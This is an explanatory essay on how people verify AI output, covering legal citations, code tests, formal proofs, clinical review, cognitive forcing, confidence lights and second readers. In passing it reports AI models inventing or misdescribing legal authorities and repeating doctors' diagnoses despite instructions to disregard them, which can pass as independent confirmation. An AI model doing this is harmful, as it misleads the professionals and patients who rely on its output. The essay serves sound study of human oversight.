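| Does the source exist? | Looks up the citation in a court database | Invented cases, wrong volume numbers |
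| Does it say this? | Finds the page and reads the passage | False quotations, wrong pages, misdescribed rulings |
| Does it support the conclusion? | Reads the facts and the court's reasoning | Overgeneralisation, faulty reasoning |
| Is it still good authority? | Searches for later decisions and new legislation | Overturned or outdated law |

The deposit decision might be real and contain the sentence about 30 days, but concern a shop lease when different rules apply to homes. The lawyer would discover that only at the third check. The legislature may also have changed the period to 60 days since the decision, which nobody could learn by reading the decision itself. Doctors and researchers can ask the same four questions about a guideline or a journal article, which may since have been replaced or retracted.

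When a claim passes one check, the next can seem unnecessary. The surgeon's letter was on file, for example, but in it the surgeon advised against the tablets. Opening the source isn't always enough. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had the company's table in front of them and still missed most of the errors that required knowledge of accounting rules to detect.

A lawyer checking whether a case exists can still get the wrong answer by looking in the wrong place. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court? (2026)* quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI-generated answer in an internet search. Even a reputable secondary source may be wrong. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who keeps a database of such incidents, lists an American case in which a declaration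 cited a nonexistent decision reported by Bloomberg Law. The safest sources are the court's own record and established law reports.

When a cited case turns out not to exist, the lawyer has to find a real authority for the statement it supported or remove the statement too. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers removed the fake cases but left in the statements of law that went with them. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court found that this did not correct the brief and called it a coverup.

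None of the four checks will reveal an omission, because each starts from a claim in the draft. If the brief leaves out a decision that favours the landlord, the tenant's lawyer will find it only by searching the law on deposits separately. Court rules tend to require only some of the four checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a new Florida requirement to verify that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could meet that requirement with a real, correctly quoted case that doesn't support the argument.

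### What the court records count

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill, it had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

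These figures can't show how often lawyers file invented material, because nobody knows how many filings they wrote using a model. The database also leaves out errors that lawyers fixed before filing, that nobody challenged or that a judge mentioned only in passing. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, and some of the others record just a warning.

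The growth is also hard to interpret. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, compares 1,333 entries in April 2026 with around 90 a year earlier. Lawyers were using AI more, but judges and opponents had probably also started looking harder for errors.

Other counts define cases differently. The barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) by including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau also counted other problems with AI tools, including a case in which a police officer had prompted Microsoft's Copilot for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement.

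### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Of the 50 most recent decisions in a January 2026 version of the database, 47 involved an invented source, 17 a misdescribed source, 10 a false quotation and 2 overturned law. Many involved more than one kind of error.

Models may invent cases more often than they misdescribe them, but invented cases are also much easier to catch. An opponent or a court clerk can search for the citation and learn within a minute that the case doesn't exist. This takes no legal judgement and leaves little to argue about. To catch a misdescribed case, someone has to read it and compare it with the brief, and lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means. A judge may also take a stretched reading for ordinary advocacy and never suspect that a model produced it, and then the error wouldn't enter the database.

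In 16 of the 17 decisions with a misdescribed source, the filing also contained an invented one. An invented case may prompt the judge to read the other citations closely, though careless filers may just make both kinds of error. The exception was Tolbert v. State, in which a lawyer's filing contained false quotations, a misdescribed case and an overturned one. The court referred the lawyer to the bar.

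Courts also miss errors in filings they suspect. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the judge gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin's checking software found at least two invented items and several misdescriptions in it.

Better tools may reduce the number of invented cases without solving the harder problem of misdescribed ones. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Retrieval should do more to prevent invented cases than misdescribed ones, since a model can still misdescribe a document it has retrieved. If so, the database could grow more slowly while just as many misdescribed cases reach the courts.

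Spot checks are unreliable when a paper has few invented references. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the affected papers tracked by a researcher named Topaz had only one or two among several dozen references. If a paper has 40 references and one is invented, an editor who looks up ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. An editor should therefore check that every reference exists, which software can largely do, and save reading time for the references that matter most to the paper's conclusions.

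### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers (Carrier Management, 2026), filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to Judge Martin Glenn.

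Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked who had finished them. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before sending work to a court. The firm also had a general process for reviewing legal citations.

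According to passages of the letter in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm's lawyers did not follow the AI policy when they prepared the motion. The general citation review then "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI" and also missed other errors that seemed to be at least partly human. In those passages, Dietderich does not explain why the reviewers missed the errors.

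A review that compared each citation with its source should have caught both human and machine errors, so the missed human errors suggest that fluent machine text wasn't the only problem. Wilbur reports dozens of corrections across several documents, many of them to page references or descriptions of rulings.

Skipped checks and missed errors need different remedies. If lawyers skip a required check, the firm can ask for evidence that they did it, such as a copy of each cited page with the relevant passage marked. Course completion records don't provide that evidence. If reviewers do the check and still miss errors, the firm needs to know what share of errors they catch, which it could measure by planting errors in practice briefs.

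The motion was in the court record for more than a week before the apology. The opposing lawyers, who had the training and a strong motive to look up every case, noticed the problems. A patient who receives a wrong reply from a doctor usually has neither the training nor a strong motive to check it.

### Reading code and running it

A programmer can check a model's code by running tests on it. A test is a short piece of code that gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a model writes a function that books a follow-up appointment one month after a visit. The function adds one to the month, which works for 15 March but fails for 31 January, because there is no 31 February. A reviewer could easily miss this error, but a test with 31 January would expose it.

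Tests only cover the inputs that someone tries, however. In an ordinary year, the appointment function fails on 7 of the 365 dates. If a share q of possible inputs triggers an error, the chance that n random tests find it is:

Chance of finding the error = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Random tests can miss a bug in a date function that fails on only seven days a year, all near the ends of months. Ten random dates would expose the bug about 18% of the time, and 100 would expose it about 86% of the time. A programmer who thinks to test the ends of months needs only one date. If a model writes both the function and its tests, though, the tests may contain the same mistake.

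Reviewers still need to read AI-generated code, but Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives two reasons to expect them to do it badly. First, programmers usually can't change a system successfully unless they understand it, so writing code without AI tests their understanding. A reviewer can approve a model's change that has passed the automated tests without understanding it, and nothing will expose the gap. Second, human mistakes have many causes, such as a slip or an overloaded memory, and a colleague who thinks differently can often spot them. A model's mistakes are harder to spot because it produces plausible code even when the code is faulty.

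The argument is plausible, but it draws on general psychology, not on experiments comparing how well people review code written by models and code written by colleagues. Spinellis ends by advising more vigilance, but Mackworth's volunteers watching the dial showed that people can't stay vigilant for long, so running another test is more dependable.

Once faulty code gets into a project, it can stay there for months. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI coding assistants had written or helped to write in 6,299 public projects. The researchers used static analysis, which inspects code for known warning signs without running it, to check the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 464,900 issues they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the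 project.

| Time since the issue appeared | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The flat pattern suggests that programmers fix many of these issues early and leave the rest alone, since fewer of the older ones would remain if programmers kept finding and fixing them. But the older and newer issues come from different commits, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

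Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but needn't break it, made up 89.3% of the issues, and some programmers may have seen them and not cared. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Someone can also remove an issue without noticing it, by deleting or rewriting the surrounding code. The 22.7% is therefore not the share of defects that reviewers missed. Liu and colleagues also had no comparison group of commits written by people alone, so the study doesn't show that AI-written code ages worse.

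Mechanical checks are useful for the correctness issues, about 82% of which were undefined names, where the code uses something it never created. Static analysis can flag such an error immediately, and so can any test that runs the affected line. In one popular project, Firecrawl, an AI assistant wrote code that passed on a value called "cache" that didn't exist, which would crash the program whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

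Errors of meaning are harder to find with automated tools. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures these tools detect. For example, an online shop might let customers use the same discount code twice. The program runs normally, so a reviewer has to know the shop's rule to see the problem.

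### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't do for most programs. In formal verification, someone states in a mathematical language what a program must do and then proves that it does. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject it.

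Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would take almost six years to read at one line a second without stopping.

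Someone has to read the statements being proved, though not every proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system.

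That is a strong guarantee against many attacks, but it doesn't mean the libraries give correct answers. A drug-dosing library could satisfy the same property and still double every dose. Its users would need a proof of a different property, which someone who understands dosing would have to specify.

Errors now get in when the property to be proved is stated wrongly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI translator a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator turned the claim into formal language but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. A reviewer could catch this without reading the proof by asking for one value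 of x that meets the condition.

When AI systems translate mathematics into formal language, they often change its meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI system wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. If all the faithful statements were among those accepted, about a third of the accepted ones meant something else. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company with an interest in the problem, but the evidence they cite comes from academic papers.

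Even a property that correctly captures what was intended can be proved about a description that doesn't match the real code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a data storage system, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic's project avoided much of this risk by working on the libraries' compiled code, although its proofs still depend on the model of the chip and operating system.

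A machine-checked proof can be valid and still fail to support the paper it accompanies if it states the wrong theorem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had written with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Every independent checking program run on the proof has accepted it, although nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Mathematicians knew what the proof had to establish because Lean's shared library already contained a definition of the hypothesis that they had reviewed. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) contrasts this with an October release by OpenAI, in which about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed.

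### Choosing what to check first

Nobody has time to make every check on every claim. The earlier rule for when a doctor should open a chart assumed that doing so would always reveal an error, but real checks miss some. A more general rule is to check when

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance the check finds it × loss avoided

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and an error in the brief costs $3,000, the median of the amounts recorded for American lawyers in Charlotin's database. The other figures below are guesses for a single citation.

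| Check | Cost | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case | $5 | 1% | 99% | $30 |
| Search for later decisions | $10 | 1% | 95% | $29 |
| Read the passage and reasoning | $75 | 5% | 80% | $120 |
| Reread the brief's own sentence | $5 | 7% | 2% | $4 |

The first three checks are worth making. If time is short, the lawyer should make them in order of savings per dollar, first looking up every case, then searching for later decisions, then reading. Rereading costs as little as looking up the case, but it isn't worthwhile because it so rarely reveals an error, though in principle it could reveal any of them.

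The rule's weakness is that the lawyer has to guess the chance of an error. Reading the passage is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 3%. Overconfident lawyers will guess too low and may skip passages worth reading.

A lawyer could measure the error rate in a model's citations, instead of guessing it, by thoroughly checking a random sample, but this takes a lot of work. Even if the check caught every error, the lawyer would need about 95 correct citations in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 3%. A new version of the model could then change the rate.

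The $3,000 loss estimate is also uncertain. It covers penalties and fees but not what a client loses when a judge rejects the argument. If the true loss is $30,000, reading the passage is worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.3%.

A rough guess at the error rate is sometimes enough to decide whether to check. Suppose opening the medication list costs a dollar of the doctor's time and reveals 95% of dangerous interactions, and a serious bleed costs at least $10,000. The check is then worthwhile if more than one in 9,500 such replies overlooks an interaction. The doctor may not know whether the true figure is one in 50 or one in 1,000, but should open the list in either case.

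## The order of work, warnings and confidence signals

A doctor who opens the medication list before reading the ibuprofen reply will have warfarin in mind from the start. A clinic can try to change how reviewers work by reordering the steps, adding a pause or a question, or attaching a warning to the draft.

Any of these changes could raise the hit rate just by making reviewers object more often, so measuring sensitivity (d′) also requires counting the sound drafts they reject.

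### Judging before seeing the model's opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of work on 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, and could then revise their answers after seeing the model's. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases.

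| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before seeing the model's | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing the model's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval of 1.1 to 16.

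This doesn't show that reading the model's opinion first makes anyone a better reviewer. The model outscored the doctors, so a doctor who copied its answers would have done very well. Everett and colleagues also planted no errors, so the trial doesn't measure what share of errors doctors caught in either order. Among doctors who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12, which suggests that the model sometimes led doctors to abandon better answers. The other group has no matching count because those doctors had no earlier answers to compare.

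Part of the gain from 75% to 82% may also have come from the doctors taking a second look at each case. An earlier trial with the same cases found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett trial.

The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, so it tested a model that is now well out of date. A newer model would probably be right more often, so reading its opinion first would help more on average.

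Answering first also had a drawback, because the doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case and the model tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first and 3% when the model did. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Doctors can avoid this by writing down their opinion but giving the model only the case.

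Answering before reading the draft gives the reviewer something to compare it with. Before reading the ibuprofen reply, the doctor could write "check blood thinners and kidneys". If the draft mentioned neither, the omission would be obvious. This should raise sensitivity as well as the hit rate, but only for problems the doctor knows to look for, and Everett's trial did not test this effect. People can also abandon their first answer. The dermatology doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered alone first, and some still gave up correct answers for the model's wrong ones.

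### Making the reader stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick acceptance of an answer so that they have to think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis.

Most later work on forcing and AI advice builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 American crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to identify the right ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing measures, participants had to choose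 an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | With forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The three forcing measures reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The measures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

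Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's right suggestions. The averages imply that rejections of right suggestions rose from about 28% without forcing to 33% with it, while rejections of wrong suggestions rose from 36% to 52%. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions and somewhat better at choosing which ones to reject, although this is a rough estimate from rounded averages.

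The balance looks less favourable when errors are rare. If 5% of 1,000 suggestions were wrong and the rates changed by the same amounts, people would reject eight more wrong suggestions and about 48 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile if a missed error could put a patient in hospital. A 30-second wait on each suggestion would also add more than eight hours in total.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the versions, people tended to handle the AI's errors best when they liked and trusted the system least. A clinic that chooses software based on its doctors' preferences may therefore pick a version that lets more errors through.

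Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing made both halves of the sample much better at finding the right ingredient, but only the half with the higher need for cognition became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

Forcing measures don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

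### More objections without better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people responded to good and bad advice from GPT-4o. The 400 American crowdworkers answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

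One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw highlighting on words the model had given low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answers differed from the advice, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

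| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Implied answer | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Participants had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, yet those given plain advice still followed wrong advice 56% of the time. Highlighting raised the hit rate by 18 points and the false alarm rate by 14, so it mostly made people more willing to object. The implied answer achieved a slightly better balance between hits and false alarms, but Bo and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason.

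Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. That is surprising for such a simple measure, and the result may not be reliable. The researchers tested three measures on two tasks, which made a success by chance more likely, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve this balance on the jars.

The jar task also shows how forcing can backfire. The group with implied answers had to do the last step of the calculation to get the model's estimate. If following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the model's number, people with plain advice rejected 39% of the bad advice and 20% of the good. Those who had to finish the calculation rejected 55% of both, so they caught more bad advice but no longer distinguished it from good. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the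 advice as the plain-advice group. Bo and colleagues suspect that many people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

Reviewers also cannot rely on feeling that they have thought the matter through. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

Cognitive forcing gives people time to think but no new evidence, which may explain why it often fails to help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A pause helps if the reviewer uses it to make an easy check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

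A forcing question can also help the reviewer see what to check. One of the prompts in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* asks people to identify an assumption behind a step in the model's plan. The ibuprofen reply assumes that the patient takes nothing that interacts with ibuprofen. A doctor who recognised that assumption would know to open the medication list, while one who only waited 30 seconds might reread the dose instead.

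### General warnings and checklists

A general warning is the easiest measure to apply, because the same sentence can go under every draft. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning in a randomised trial. Medical students who saw it were no less likely to take the model's diagnostic advice than those who didn't. The trial therefore gave no evidence that the warning raised their hit rate or their readiness to object.

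Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this and related experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI.

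The disclaimer in Bo's experiment did better, but its readers saw it only a few times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that never changes. A doctor would see the same disclaimer under every draft and, because nearly all the drafts would be sound, would soon have good reason to stop reading it.

Telling people where a model tends to fail looks more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people detect an AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a clinic could tell its doctors that the software often overlooks other medicines. The doctors would then know which replies to check and what to look for, which could raise sensitivity. The clinic would have to update the advice whenever a new model made different errors.

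Checklists have a stronger record in surgery, though even there the evidence conflicts. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009), deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. But in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), which covered 101 hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted checklists, so other improvements could have contributed. Surgical checklists also help a team coordinate, a benefit that doesn't apply to a doctor reading alone.

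How much a checklist helps a reviewer probably depends on what its items require. The doctor can answer "Is this reply accurate?" from the overall impression they already have, so that item at most makes them more cautious. "Compare the reply with the medication list" requires outside evidence and can reveal an omission, so it should raise both the hit rate and sensitivity. Even then, a ticked box doesn't prove that the reviewer did the check. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual required lawyers to check every citation, but the invented case still reached the court.

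### A traffic light for each recommendation

A signal that varies from draft to draft can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, reports a test of such a signal by the team that ran the earlier trial with planted errors. Seventy-two doctors trained in using language models each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

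The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the percentage was the average of the three ratings. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

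This result is promising. The gain was about half as large as the loss that planted errors caused in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and set-ups. If the score weights all six cases equally and the signals made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points.

But as in the earlier trial, the score grades the doctor's whole analysis of each case, not the share of errors caught. Because half the recommendations were wrong, a doctor who became more suspicious of all of them might also have scored higher. The signals probably did help doctors catch errors, but we can't tell from the overall score how much of the gain came from getting better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

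The design also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light, because the same doctors received both. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) tested five ways of describing an AI's performance with 272 participants and found that stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. If that holds for the doctors in the trial, most of the effect came from the light. But the light, whatever its colour, might have helped partly by drawing attention to the recommendation. To test that, the researchers would need a group whose lights were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

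Planted errors may also make the light look better than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. When the researchers altered a recommendation, GPT-5.1 could detect a conflict with the answer it would have generated. It would be less likely to flag its own mistakes. A fairer test would use the model's naturally occurring errors.

### When the light is green and the answer is wrong

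In the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues set out strict rules for the colours. The light is red when average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange when it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

Averaging can hide useful disagreement between models. Suppose the test accuracy is 90%, two models are 100% confident and the third is 75% confident. The average is about 92%, so the light is orange, just as it would be if all three were about 92% confident. The doctor would learn more from seeing that one model was less confident than the others, and why.

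A green light on a wrong answer is more dangerous, because it gives the doctor a reason not to check. The overall hit rate depends on how often this happens:

Hit rate = s × (share caught after a warning) + (1 − s) × (share caught after a green light)

Suppose a doctor catches 30% of the errors in a language model's drafts without a warning light. With the light, the doctor catches 60% of the errors in drafts marked red or orange, but only 10% of those in drafts marked green. If the light marks 80% of wrong drafts red or orange, the doctor catches 50% of errors overall. If it marks 40%, the doctor catches 30%, the same as without the light. If it marks only 20%, the doctor catches 20%, which is worse than having no light.

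The ibuprofen reply could easily get a green light. If the three models were given only the patient's question and the draft, they might all rate the reply as sound with high confidence, because the warfarin appears in neither. Adding more models wouldn't help unless they were also given the medication list. The light may therefore work well for errors in the text but badly for omissions that depend on information elsewhere. Before showing the light to doctors, a clinic could plant both kinds of error in drafts and count how many of each get a green light.

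Showing how the system has performed on similar cases may be better. In the study Wang describes, this information improved decisions, especially when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. For the ibuprofen reply, the doctor might see that 12 of the last 60 drafts about painkillers had overlooked another medicine. That would be a good reason to open the medication list even if every model gave the answer with high confidence. But the clinic would have to check those 60 drafts thoroughly to get an accurate count.

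## Second readers and machine critics

A clinic could also have a second doctor read every draft. Suppose each doctor misses 70% of the errors, like the one in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the errors. But two readers often miss the same errors, and then the second adds less:

Share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each reader misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. r is 0 when a miss by one doctor makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when they always miss the same errors. When r is 0.5, both doctors miss 59.5% of the errors, and the second doctor catches only 15% of the errors that got past the first, instead of the 30% caught when r is 0.

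Suppose the clinic looks again at any draft that either doctor flags, and the doctors' false alarms overlap to the same degree as their misses. For 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong:

| | One doctor | Two doctors, r = 0 | Two doctors, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors released | 35 | about 25 | about 30 |
| Sound drafts flagged | about 48 | about 93 | about 70 |

A second full reading stops five to ten more errors, but it gives less reassurance than a clinic might expect. With a correlation of 0.5, a draft that has passed one doctor has a 3.7% chance of being wrong, and one that has passed both has a 3.3% chance.

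### Why readers miss the same errors

Two doctors can work in separate rooms and still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are visible in the text and each doctor misses 40% of those. The other half show up only in the patient's chart, which neither doctor opens. Each doctor then misses 70% of all errors, and both miss 58%, so their misses have a correlation of about 0.43. The missing warfarin in the ibuprofen reply is an error of the second kind, so adding more readers wouldn't help unless one of them opened the medication list.

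Shared training has a similar effect, since doctors who learned the same outdated advice will all pass a draft that repeats it. A second reader may also defer to the first. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which people checked research reports written by AI. Second reviewers whose expertise was slightly outside the topic often deferred to the first reviewer, which can raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. A clinic can avoid some of this deference by hiding the first verdict until the second doctor has given theirs.

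People who never speak to each other can reach the same answer because they took advice from the same AI system. In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose an option for the agent to favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. At that rate, two analysts whose agents favoured the same option would both choose it about 74% of the time. Such judgement calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a manager could easily mistake the analysts' agreement for two independent opinions.

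But agents that work separately don't always converge. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared coding agents with teams of human analysts on a social science question. OpenAI's Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. Changing the prompt had a large effect on an agent's verdict but almost none on its estimates. Several runs of one model can therefore use different methods and still reach the same conclusion because they were given the same instructions.

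### When AI advice makes errors less alike

AI advice can also reduce the number of errors that people make in common. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, asked 336 medical students with no experience of radiology to judge whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. An image-recognition system classified 25 of the scans correctly. Some students saw its output during a short training session, some while making their diagnoses, some during both and some during neither.

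The researchers then used the students' answers to simulate committees of three, in which the third opinion decided the case if the first two differed.

| When students had AI output | One student's accuracy | Committee's accuracy | Committee's accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Training only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
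| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Without AI, a committee was only two percentage points more accurate than a single student, because students tended to misdiagnose the same scans. When students saw AI output while diagnosing, a committee was eight points more accurate than one student. When students had AI only during training, committees fell seven points short of the accuracy that independent errors would have allowed, compared with six points without AI.

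He and colleagues also counted how many of the other 83 students in a group had made the same error as a given student. The average was 47 without AI, 26 with AI during diagnosis and 21 with AI in both phases. Some of that drop was inevitable because the students made fewer errors. But if errors had been spread evenly over the scans, the counts would have been about 27, 21 and 16, so the excess overlap also fell, from about 20 students without AI to about 5 with it.

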